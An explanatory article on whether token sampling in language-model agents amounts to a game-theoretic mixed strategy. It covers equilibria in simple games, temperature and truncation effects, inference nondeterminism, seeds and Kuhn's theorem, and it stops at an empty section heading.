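# Token sampling noise and deliberate randomization in language-model agents

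## What is deliberate randomization, and how does it differ from sampling noise?

Deliberate randomization means choosing an action at random, with probabilities the player set beforehand, usually to keep an opponent from predicting the choice. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gives the examples of shops that hold sales at random times so that rivals and shoppers cannot anticipate prices, and tax authorities that audit at random to deter evasion.

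A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also behaves randomly, but for reasons unrelated to opponents. It writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are. The resulting variation, called sampling noise, means that the same prompt can lead to different replies, or to different actions when the model works as an agent acting for a user. Whether sampling noise can replace deliberate randomization depends on what randomizing does for a player, which game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, describes exactly.

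### Matching pennies

Two players each secretly place a penny heads or tails up, then reveal it. If the pennies match, one player (the matcher) wins 1 from the other; if they differ, the matcher pays 1. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player wins what the other loses.

A pure strategy is a plan that fixes one action for every situation the player may face. Matching pennies has a single situation, so each player has two pure strategies, heads and tails. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, drawn once before play. In matching pennies, the probability p of heads fully describes it. In games with several decisions, a player can instead hold a separate lottery at each one, which game theorists call a behavior strategy. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to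 the others'.

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium of this game, because one player always gains by switching. If the pennies match, the mismatching player does better by switching, and if they differ, the matcher does. Osborne (2004), in the textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, finds the equilibrium when both players can randomize. Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q. The pennies then match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals 1 − q + p(2q − 1). If q is below 1/2, then 2q − 1 is negative, so the matcher does best by always playing tails. But the opponent's best response to that is always to play heads, which contradicts q being below 1/2. If q is above 1/2, the matcher should always play heads and the opponent should always play tails, which is also a contradiction. So q must be 1/2, where the probability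 of a match no longer depends on p. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that p must also be 1/2. Each player then earns 0 on average.

Now suppose an agent plays heads with some other probability p, against a matcher who knows p but cannot see the coming draw. The matcher earns an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, by playing heads and 1 − 2p by playing tails. It picks the better option and so earns |2p − 1| per round. This is the agent's exploitability, meaning how much more a best-responding opponent earns against the agent's strategy than against the equilibrium mixture (the action probabilities a player uses in equilibrium). Exploitability is 0.2 at 60 percent heads, 0.8 at 90 percent, and 1 at 100 percent, where the agent loses its whole stake every round.

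### The hiding game

Matching pennies is misleading in one respect. Its equilibrium mixture is the fair coin, so any even-handed noise looks like good play. A game with lopsided prizes corrects the impression. An agent hides an item Left or Right, and a seeker looks in one of the two places. The agent loses whatever the seeker wins:

| | Item is Left | Item is Right |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker looks Left | 7 | 0 |
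| Seeker looks Right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent hides Left with probability p and the seeker knows p. The seeker earns 7p on average by looking Left and 1 − p by looking Right, and will choose whichever is larger. The agent wants to make that larger number as small as possible. Since 7p rises with p and 1 − p falls, this happens when 7p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/8. The seeker then earns an average of 7/8 (0.875) a round wherever it looks, and any other p would let it earn more. Similarly, if the seeker looks Left with probability q, the agent loses 7q on average by hiding Left and 1 − q by hiding Right. Setting these equal gives q = 1/8. The seeker rarely looks Left, where the prize is larger, because the agent rarely hides there.

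| How the agent hides | Chance of Left | Seeker earns by looking Left | Seeker earns by looking Right | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mixture | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Always Right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

A fair coin is as random as a two-way choice can be, but an agent that uses one loses four times the equilibrium amount. That is far worse than always hiding Right, which loses only 1 even when everybody knows the agent does it. Randomizing helps here only with roughly the right probabilities. It beats always hiding Right only while 7p is below 1, meaning the agent hides Left less than one time in seven. At 15 percent the agent already loses 1.05 a round. Each percentage point above 1/8 adds 0.07 to the loss and each point below adds 0.01, so an agent unsure of its own probabilities should lean toward Right.

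Against a seeker who plays the equilibrium mixture, the agent loses 0.875 wherever it hides. This indifference holds in general. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes by Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), proves that strategies form a mixed equilibrium exactly when every action a player uses with positive probability is a best response to what the others do. A player who mixes correctly therefore gains nothing directly from any one draw. The reason to keep to 1/8 is that the seeker could exploit an agent that strayed from it.

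### Token draws and chosen probabilities

An agent hiding an item may choose Left on one occasion and Right on another because of token sampling or because of deliberate randomization. Token sampling can produce either answer whenever the model gives both words some probability. Those probabilities come from the model's training and the wording of the prompt, and the draw works the same way whether the model is hiding an item or writing a recipe. In deliberate randomization, the agent works out, or a user tells it, that Left should come up one time in eight, and some procedure then picks the action with that probability. Foster separates selecting a mixture from implementing it because a player can fail at either step. A player may compute 1/8 correctly but then answer Right every time, or may reproduce any distribution on request but choose 50/50 when left to itself.

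Sampling noise may still happen to give the right probability. If a model's reply ends in Left with a probability of exactly 1/8, a seeker who meets it once does no better than against a player who chose that probability on purpose. If noise makes the probability of Left 2 percent, the agent loses 0.98 a round, barely less than if it always hid Right, and at 30 percent it loses 2.1. But the right probability on one prompt is little evidence that the model will also get it right on the next, where the prizes or the names of the hiding places may differ.

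A deliberate mixture has four properties that an outside observer can check. Its action frequencies match the target. They change with the opponent's payoffs but not with the player's own. They don't depend on the actions' labels or the order in which a prompt lists them. Successive choices are independent of one another. An opponent can exploit a player whose mixture lacks even one of these properties.

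Frequencies are the simplest case, since the seeker's earnings of 7p or 1 − p depend on nothing else in a single round. The equilibrium at 1/8 and the break-even point at 1/7 differ by about 1.8 percentage points, and an observer needs some 1,300 choices to measure a frequency that finely at the usual 95 percent confidence. Averages over many players can also hide individual departures from equilibrium. Foster recounts that this often happens in laboratory games, where the pooled frequencies of human subjects approach equilibrium while individual subjects do not. An opponent who faces one individual repeatedly can exploit that individual's habits.

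The agent's equilibrium probability of hiding Left depends on the seeker's prizes rather than its own. Suppose someone pays the agent a bonus of 1 each time it hides Left, whether or not the seeker finds the item. The agent's equilibrium probability stays at 1/8, because the seeker's prizes have not changed and only 1/8 leaves the seeker with nothing to gain from one place over the other. The seeker now looks Left one time in four, up from one in eight. In a strictly zero-sum game, an observer cannot separate the effects of the two players' prizes, because changing one player's prizes also changes the other's. Foster therefore uses an asymmetric matching pennies game from the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Row earns k units for Top against Left, 2 for Bottom against Right and 1 otherwise, while Column earns 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match. Row's equilibrium chance of Top is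 one half whatever k is, while Column's chance of Left is 1/k. When Goeree and Holt set k = 8, 96 percent of their human subjects playing Row chose Top. A Column player who expected that could earn 1.96 units a round by always choosing Right, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium. Foster had language models play the same roles.

Labels and listing order matter because the opponent often sees them too. Suppose an agent always hides in whichever place its instructions mention first, and the instructions mention Left first in one round out of eight. The agent chooses Left at the equilibrium frequency of 1/8, but a seeker who reads the same instructions finds the item every time and wins 1.75 a round on average, twice the equilibrium figure. To detect such patterns, Foster wrote twelve versions of each prompt, using three pairs of letters as action names, both ways of assigning the letters, and both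 listing orders.

Independence between rounds becomes important once the same players meet repeatedly. An agent might treat "one time in eight" as a quota and hide Left exactly once in every block of eight rounds, at a random position. Its frequencies are again perfect. But a seeker who knows the habit can look Left until the item turns up there, winning 7, and then look Right for the rest of the block, winning 1 each time. This averages 10.5 per block, or about 1.31 per round, which is 50% more than the equilibrium allows. People make a related mistake when they try to produce random sequences of heads and tails. They switch too often, which lets a practised opponent guess the next choice better than chance.

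### What is a mixed strategy supposed to be?

Checking for the four marks doesn't require knowing how a player arrives at a choice, which game theorists have long disagreed about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces the literal reading of mixed strategies to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for whom a player uses a random device to hide the choice. According to the entry, this makes sense for matching pennies but less sense where players have shared interests and would rather reveal their choices. The literal reading also leaves unclear why a player would bother to randomize when every action in the mixture has the same expected payoff. Osborne and Rubinstein call it naive. They point out that a tax authority wants taxpayers to know its audit odds and cares what those odds are, while a child playing matching pennies is mostly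 guessing the other child's move or trying to mislead.

Other interpretations of mixed strategies don't require a player to toss a coin. Osborne explains that in a large population, half of the people who play the matcher could always show heads and half always tails, and an opponent who draws one of them at random would face the same odds as against a tossed coin. In John Harsanyi's 1973 purification theorem, the variation comes from small private differences in payoff, such as moods, that the opponent cannot see. In a related interpretation, players act on private information that they regard as irrelevant to the game. Osborne and Rubinstein consider this interpretation fragile because if a manager's decisions depend on breakfast, a change in the price of eggs may alter how often the manager takes each action.

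Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, had every player choose a definite pure strategy, so the probabilities express only the other players' uncertainty about that choice. Brandenburger and Aumann (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed that in a two-player game, if the players know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures about what the opponent will do, those conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, complained that theorists use the word "strategy" in a way that does not fit its usual understanding, which causes confusion.

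The beliefs reading predicts little about behaviour. An agent that hid Right every round would satisfy it, as long as the seeker kept believing that the probability of Left was 1/8. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* brings concealment back in. In its model, each player has a private estimate of how likely the opponent is to have found out his mixed strategy. This enlarged game has equilibria that approximate those of the original, and in them almost every type of player strictly prefers the strategy he uses. The model fits language models rather well. Many users run the same language model, and an opponent can query a copy as often as time and money allow, so false beliefs about its habits need not last. Foster makes the related point that experience against one agent could help an opponent beat other instances of the same model. The philosophical dispute matters less for such a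 player than for people, since on any reading a well-informed seeker must assign Left a probability of 1/8.

### Do people randomize on purpose?

Economists have also asked whether people randomize deliberately when they have no opponent. People offered the same pair of gambles several times often don't choose the same one each time. Their preferences may shift, or they may make mistakes, but in 1985 Mark Machina suggested that they may want to randomize. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, rules out a strict preference for randomizing, because under it a lottery between two gambles is never worth more than the better gamble. *Deliberately Stochastic*, by Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, develops a formal theory that allows this preference, in which people vary their choices to reach the lottery they most prefer among those available.

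*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015; journal version 2017) reports an experiment that tested directly whether people want to randomize. The experimenters asked 80 subjects each question three times at long intervals, without announcing the repeats. Later they asked most of the same questions three times in a row, after telling subjects that each would be repeated. Moods should hardly change between a question and its immediate repeat, so variation there is evidence of intent. Ninety percent of subjects varied their answers across the distant repeats, and 71 percent did so across the immediate ones, almost always on questions where neither gamble was clearly better. At least once, 29 percent paid a small fee to let a simulated coin decide. Of those who changed their answers within a run of repeats, 79 percent said afterwards that they had meant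 to, commonly as a hedge. A later survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), describes a study in which 53 percent of subjects accepted a free coin flip. It also describes records from a German university admissions system where 14 percent of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings, although only one ranking, picked at random, would count.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, dispute what the variation means. They reanalysed the 2017 data and found that the "hard" questions were also the ones where the two gambles were nearly equal in value, which is where ordinary noise in judgement should produce the most inconsistency. In one of their own three experiments, the mixtures people asked for did not match the proportions the same people produced over repeated choices. When a coin flip cost money, people took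 it 4.5 percent of the time, and 165 of 221 participants never did. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent variation and came nearer to the view that it is deliberate. They tied it to conflicts between the gambles' most striking features and found that difficulty could not explain it. The comparison within individuals seems the most telling evidence, because it tests whether people's choices match what they want to do. Some people clearly like to randomize when offered a coin flip, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept, but it does not follow that their everyday inconsistency is deliberate.

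Noise that grows as the options approach equal value would also hurt a player in a game. Against a seeker playing the equilibrium strategy, the agent's expected loss is the same whether it hides Left or Right. If its choices varied only because the options looked equally good, it would hide Left half the time, and a seeker who noticed would collect 3.5 a round.

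## How does token sampling set the probability of each action?

Suppose an agent in the hiding game has to reply with a single word, Left or Right. The model first computes a score, called a logit, for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, and these scores are converted into token probabilities. As *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes, the software adds each chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete, and a program then parses the reply into an action.

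### From logits to a draw

The softmax formula converts logits into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, then

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing one token's probability by another's gives exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), so the odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits and on the temperature.

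Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent whose logits are 2.5 for looking up an order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent, respectively. The chance of a denial rises to 8 percent at temperature 2 and falls to 0.1 percent at temperature 0.5.

To choose a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along that interval and picks the token whose segment contains the number. If Left comes first and has probability 1/8, any draw below 0.125 produces Left. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest logit. A temperature setting of zero usually means greedy decoding, because the sampling formula divides by the temperature and is undefined at zero. A greedy agent that answers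 in one word should therefore play a pure strategy.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation ranks the tokens from most to least likely and keeps the shortest run from the top whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Truncation can remove a rare action. With Left at 1/8 and Right at 7/8, a top-p threshold of 0.9 keeps both words, but a threshold of 0.85 leaves only Right. If the seeker's prize for finding the item on the Left were 49 instead of 7, the equilibrium chance of Left would be 1/50. No agent sampling with a top-p threshold of 0.95 could produce that chance, because in a two-way choice this setting drops any action with a probability of 5 percent or less. Where Foster controlled a model's settings, he set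 top-p to 1 and turned top-k off, which leaves the full distribution in place.

The program that parses the model's output also affects the probability of each action. Suppose a model gives Left 11 percent, Right 77 percent and other words the remaining 12 percent. If the program retries until it gets a valid answer, the agent chooses Left with probability 11/88, or 1/8.

### Why temperature cannot reverse a preference

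Let d be Right's logit minus Left's, and suppose each action has one token and the program ignores everything else. The softmax formula then reduces to

P(Left) = 1 / (1 + exp(d / T)).

If the model favours Right, d is positive, so exp(d / T) is greater than 1 and P(Left) is below one half at every temperature above zero. Raising T shrinks d / T toward zero, so P(Left) rises toward one half without reaching it. Lowering T makes d / T grow without limit, so P(Left) falls toward zero. If the model favours Left, the same argument applies with the actions swapped. Temperature therefore cannot make the less likely action the more likely one, and raising it always moves both probabilities toward one half, whatever mixture the game requires. Truncation cannot reverse the order either, because it removes the less likely action first.

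Temperature also preserves the order of the tokens when there are more than two. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that dividing all logits by the temperature T never changes which token ranks first. But raising the temperature spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that name no action. Foster kept a temperature setting only if at least 95 percent of replies in a first block of trials were valid.

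Solving the equation for T gives the temperature that produces a target probability π for Left: T = d / ln((1 − π) / π). A positive solution exists only when π and the model's own probability of Left are both above or both below one half. Even then, the required temperature may be higher than a service allows. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, calculate that a logit gap of 14 would need a temperature near 17 to give a 70/30 split, while commercial services allow at most 2.

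Adding a number to one token's logit can reverse a preference, unlike dividing every logit by the temperature. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* lists a setting, logit_bias, that adds a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit before sampling. A bias of b on Left changes the gap from d to d − b, which can be positive, negative or zero. To get the right mixture this way, a developer has to know both the model's gap and the game's equilibrium, and so has already worked out the strategy for the model.

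### Temperature in the hiding game

In the hiding game, the agent should choose Left one time in eight, so the odds should be 7 to 1 in favour of Right. At temperature 1, a logit gap of ln 7, about 1.95, gives exactly those odds. Temperature 2 halves the effective gap, which reduces the odds to their square root, about 2.65 to 1. Temperature 0.5 doubles the effective gap, which squares the odds to 49 to 1.

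| Temperature | Odds of Right to Left | Chance of Left | Cost to the agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 1.5 | 3.66 | 0.215 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 0.274 | 1.92 |
| No upper limit | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

At temperatures above ln 7 / ln 6, about 1.09, the agent does worse than if it always hid Right. Lowering the temperature never makes it do worse than always hiding Right. Raising the temperature to 2 to make the agent harder to predict would more than double its losses.

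The model's logit gap of ln 7 was an assumption that happened to fit the game. If the seeker's prize for Left drops from 7 to 3 and the logits stay the same, the equilibrium probability of Left rises to 1/4, and the agent needs a temperature of ln 7 / ln 3, about 1.77, to match it. At temperature 1, it loses 0.875 a round instead of the equilibrium 0.75. If both prizes are 1, the equilibrium probability of Left is 1/2, which no finite temperature reaches. If Left is worth less to the seeker than Right, the agent should hide Left more than half the time, but no temperature can raise this model's probability of Left above 1/2.

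If the seeker wins A for finding the item on the Left and B for finding it on the Right, the equilibrium odds of Right to Left are A to B. A single temperature T produces these odds in every such game only if the model's logit gap always equals T × ln(A/B). The gap itself would have to change with the seeker's prizes, because temperature only rescales it. Foster's measurements at several temperatures show the probabilities shifting toward one half, as the formula predicts.

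### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write a long text of reasoning before they name an action. Write x for the prompt, r for a reasoning text and a for the action. The action probability is then

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over every reasoning text the model could produce. P(r | x) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in r, each computed given the tokens before it. P(a | x, r) is the chance that the model names action a after that text.

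For a one-token answer there is no reasoning text r, and the sum has a single term. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can read the action's probability from one run, adding up different spellings such as "Left" and "left" if the parser accepts both. With reasoning, the sum has too many terms to compute. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different texts of 20 tokens, and reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens.

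When an agent reasons before acting, the probability of its last token in a single run can differ from the probability of the action across runs. Suppose one in eight reasoning texts concludes that the item should go Left, the others conclude Right, and the model always follows its conclusion. In every run, Left would have a probability near 0 or 1 as the final token, yet the agent would hide the item Left 1/8 of the time, with all the randomness coming from the reasoning. To the seeker, this agent would look identical to one whose reasoning never reached a conclusion and whose last token was Left with probability 1/8.

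So researchers run the model many times and count how often it chooses each action. Foster ran his open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 40 times on each of twelve versions of a prompt, or 480 times in all. If the true chance of Left is 1/8, an estimate from 480 runs has a 95 percent margin of about plus or minus 3 percentage points. In the hiding game, the two ends of that range correspond to losing 0.905 and 1.085 a round. For the commercial models, which cost more to run, he collected 120 replies, which doubles the margin to about 6 points.

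The proof about temperature also fails when the agent reasons first, because temperature then acts on every token of the reasoning as well as on the answer. Suppose a model's reasoning can open in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first opening always leads to Left, and the other two always lead to Right. At temperature 1, the agent chooses Left 40 percent of the time. At 0.25, the first opening has a probability of 61 percent, and greedy decoding makes it certain, so lowering the temperature makes the less likely action the more likely one. Raising the temperature moves the chance of Left toward one third, the share of openings that lead there, rather than toward one half. The effect of temperature on a reasoning agent's actions therefore needs to be measured, since the answer's own logits no longer determine it.

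### Temperature zero in deployed systems

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) by requesting 1,000 replies at temperature zero from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

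The cause is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up long sums. Horace He showed that the calculation repeats exactly when the same requests arrive together, and that the results vary because the server's load does. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. *DiFR* (2025) describes another source of variation. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks can depend on other requests in the batch.

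These rounding differences are small, so they change a greedy choice only when the top two logits are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 32,640 token choices, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19 percent, and in all of them the gap between the top two logits had been below 0.05. A similar test in bfloat16, a coarser number format common in deployed systems, produced 320 changes. The agent in the hiding game has a gap of 1.95, far larger than the disturbances they recorded, so if it answers in one word at temperature zero, it will in practice hide Right every time.

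Long replies are more likely to change, because a near-tie can occur at any token. If each token independently had a 0.19 percent chance of changing, a reply of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one change about 85 percent of the time. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports that with replies of at most 128 tokens, running prompts in batches of four changed the greedy output for 69 percent of 150 prompts. Checking four tokens at a time, which some systems do to speed up generation, changed it for 60 percent. Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where tiny early differences grow into different chains of thought. An agent that reasons at temperature zero can therefore take different actions on the same prompt.

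Variation of this kind makes a poor mixture because its frequencies depend on how busy the server is and may be very lopsided. If an agent's hiding place depended on a token that split like the one in the Feynman replies, the agent would choose Left 0.8 percent of the time and lose 0.992 a round.

Engineers can remove most of this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Horace He rewrote the main calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. In a separate speed test, the running time rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a widely available program for serving models. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained models to leave wider gaps between their top two tokens. This reduced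 the share of replies to mathematics problems that diverged from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. According to *DiFR*, exact repetition also requires the same model, software and type of chip each time, and outside customers rarely control any of these.

Rounding also affects sampling above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities. In the bfloat16 test, rounding typically changed a logit gap by about 0.08. At temperature 1, that would move the hiding agent's chance of Left from 12.5 percent to between 11.7 and 13.4 percent, and the agent would lose at most 0.06 a round. Setting the wrong temperature would cause a far larger loss.

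### Who sets the temperature and holds the seed

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can set the temperature and truncation freely, but customers of commercial models often cannot. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 says that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k setting returns an error. For a newer model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit these settings and says that reasoning is always on, so a one-token answer is not available. OpenAI's reference page allows temperatures from 0 to 2 but cautions that support differs for reasoning models. Token probabilities can also be unavailable: in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quote an error message that refuses requests for them with reasoning models. Foster found that the commercial providers he used did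 not disclose all their sampler settings. Without this information, a user can estimate the action probability only by counting replies.

The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but is fully determined by its starting value, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, sample identical text when they are given the same prompt and seed and run with the same software on an ordinary processor. Sampling is therefore unpredictable only to someone who lacks the seed or another part of the calculation. A seeker who had all of them could predict every hiding place, even if each place came up exactly 1/8 of the time in the long run.

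Whoever runs the sampling software holds the seed. This is the user on a private machine and normally the provider on a commercial service. OpenAI used to let customers supply a seed for their requests but has deprecated the option. Even with matching seeds, it promised only a best effort to repeat results.

Developers often fix the seed to make tests repeatable, which is risky if they leave it fixed when the agent starts playing. If the agent receives the same prompt each round and the generator restarts from the same seed, it produces the same number, so the agent always hides in the same place. One in eight seeds would make the agent hide Left, where a seeker who noticed the repetition would win 7 every round.

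## Is token sampling already a mixed strategy?

Token sampling is formally equivalent to a mixed strategy if the agent forgets nothing that matters to the game. An agent that samples its tokens makes many small random choices in sequence, which amounts to a behavior strategy. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player who remembers everything can get the same results this way as by randomly choosing a complete plan before play begins. Many agents in use do not remember everything, though, and for them the two ways of randomizing can earn different amounts against the same opponent.

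### Two ways to randomize in a game tree

Game theorists draw a game with several moves as a tree. Each branch is an action by a player or by chance, and every path from the root ends in payoffs. A player often cannot tell some positions apart, for instance because an opponent's card is face down. These positions form an information set, which works as a single decision point because the player has to treat them all alike.

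In a game tree, a player using a mixed strategy randomly draws one complete plan before play, while a player using a behavior strategy randomizes separately at each decision point. The two can differ only when a player decides at least twice, so they are equivalent in matching pennies and the hiding game, where each player decides once.

Two strategies are equivalent if they lead to every ending of the game with the same probability, whatever the other players do. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, state that, by Kuhn's theorem, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy. They quote Kuhn's description of perfect recall, in which the rules let each player remember "everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices". Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation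 of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define it more exactly. A game has perfect recall if, for any two positions that a player cannot tell apart, the player passed the same decision points in the same order and took the same action at each.

A player can have perfect recall without seeing everything. Poker players, for example, do not know each other's cards but can remember their own cards and bets. Foo and Schipper point out that most textbooks prove only that perfect recall guarantees an equivalent behavior strategy. Kuhn also proved the converse, which matters more for agents. If a player lacks perfect recall, at least one mixed strategy has no equivalent behavior strategy, so a player who randomly picks a whole plan in advance can do something that a player who randomizes at each step cannot.

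### Converting one kind into the other

To convert a behavior strategy into a mixed one, the lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form* give each pure strategy a weight equal to the product of the probabilities that the behavior strategy assigns to its actions. For example, if an agent picks Left with probability 1/8 at one decision point and 1/2 at another, the plan "Left at both" has a weight of 1/16.

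This conversion works unless play can pass through the same decision point twice. The notes give the example of a player who chooses L or R and then faces the same choice again without knowing it is the second time. Flipping a fair coin each time produces L followed by R a quarter of the time. A pure strategy fixes one action for that decision point, so it can only produce L twice or R twice, and a lottery over pure strategies can never produce L followed by R either. Kuhn's own definition of a game ruled out such repeats, as *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022) explains. Without repeats, the conversion works even if the player forgets a great deal.

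The opposite direction needs perfect recall. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, give the probability of action a at decision point h as a quotient:

P(a at h) = (weight of the plans that reach h and choose a there) / (weight of the plans that reach h)

A plan reaches h if the moves it prescribes do not rule h out.

Suppose an agent chooses A or B twice and remembers its first choice. Its mixed strategy puts probability 1/2 on the plan AA (A both times), 1/4 on AB and 1/4 on BB. The plans that start with A have a total probability of 1/2 + 1/4, so the agent should play A first with probability 3/4. If it plays A first, only AA and AB remain, with a total probability of 3/4, so it should play A again with probability (1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3. If it plays B first, only BB remains, so it plays B again. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives back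 the original strategy: 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 for AA, 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 for AB, and 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 for BB.

The 2/3 is a conditional probability, which the agent finds by ruling out the plans that don't fit its first move, so it has to remember that move. An agent that forgot its first move would have to use the same probability of A for the second move whatever the first had been. If it plays A with probability 3/4 on the first move and 1/2 on the second, each action appears as often as it should in each position. But AA then happens 3/8 of the time instead of 1/2, and B followed by A happens 1/8 of the time, though none of the agent's plans allows it. No other probabilities would fix this, because the agent can avoid B followed by A only by always opening with A, which excludes BB, or always closing with B, which excludes AA.

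### A sampled model plays a behavior strategy

A model's decision points are contexts, meaning all the text it has when it picks a token. Its actions are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the softmax probabilities define a lottery over them. Top-k and top-p truncation change only the lottery. Within a single reply, each token lengthens the context, so the model never meets the same context twice. The context also contains every token the model has already written, so the model has perfect recall of its own reply. The token-by-token lotteries can therefore be converted into a mixed strategy that produces the same distribution of replies, and the reverse conversion also works.

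Suppose the software draws one number between 0 and 1 for every context the model could reach, before the model writes anything. Each context then leads to exactly one token, so drawing the numbers is the same as drawing a pure strategy. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses a similar decomposition, in which the model and a set of noise variables fully determine the generated text. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, call a lottery of this kind product-mixed, because every decision point has its own independent random device. They prove that under perfect recall every mixed strategy is equivalent to a product-mixed one.

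Suppose that in the hiding game the agent first writes one word of reasoning, "bluff" with probability 1/4 or "safe" with probability 3/4. After "bluff" it hides the item Left half the time, and after "safe" it always hides it Right. Now suppose the random number used for sampling in each context is fixed in advance. The agent writes "bluff" if the number for the opening context is below 0.25 and "safe" otherwise. After "bluff", it writes "Left" if the number for that context is below 0.5 and "Right" otherwise. The possible transcripts are "bluff, Left", "bluff, Right" and "safe, Right", with probabilities 1/8, 1/8 and 3/4. A program that picked one of these transcripts at random with those probabilities would hide Left one time in eight, the equilibrium frequency, and a seeker could not tell it from the model. Real software draws one number per token position instead of one per context,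 but this makes no difference because the model reaches only one context at each position. Setting a seed also fixes all the numbers at once.

Kuhn's theorem applies to an agent's probabilities regardless of why the agent has them. A model that writes a soup recipe is also playing a mixed strategy, over possible recipes. A model that always hides Right plays one too, with all the weight on a single plan. Since a sampled model always uses a mixed strategy, asking whether it does is not very informative. How much the seeker wins depends on which mixed strategy the model uses, and in particular on how much weight it puts on plans that end in Left.

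The same holds for a game of several moves played in one conversation, as long as the whole conversation stays in the context. But perfect recall only makes the right behavior strategy possible. To produce the mixture of AA, AB and BB by sampling, the model has to give A a probability of 3/4 at its first move and 2/3 at its second if it played A first. The context contains the information needed for this, but the model may still assign the wrong probabilities.

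### How agents lose perfect recall

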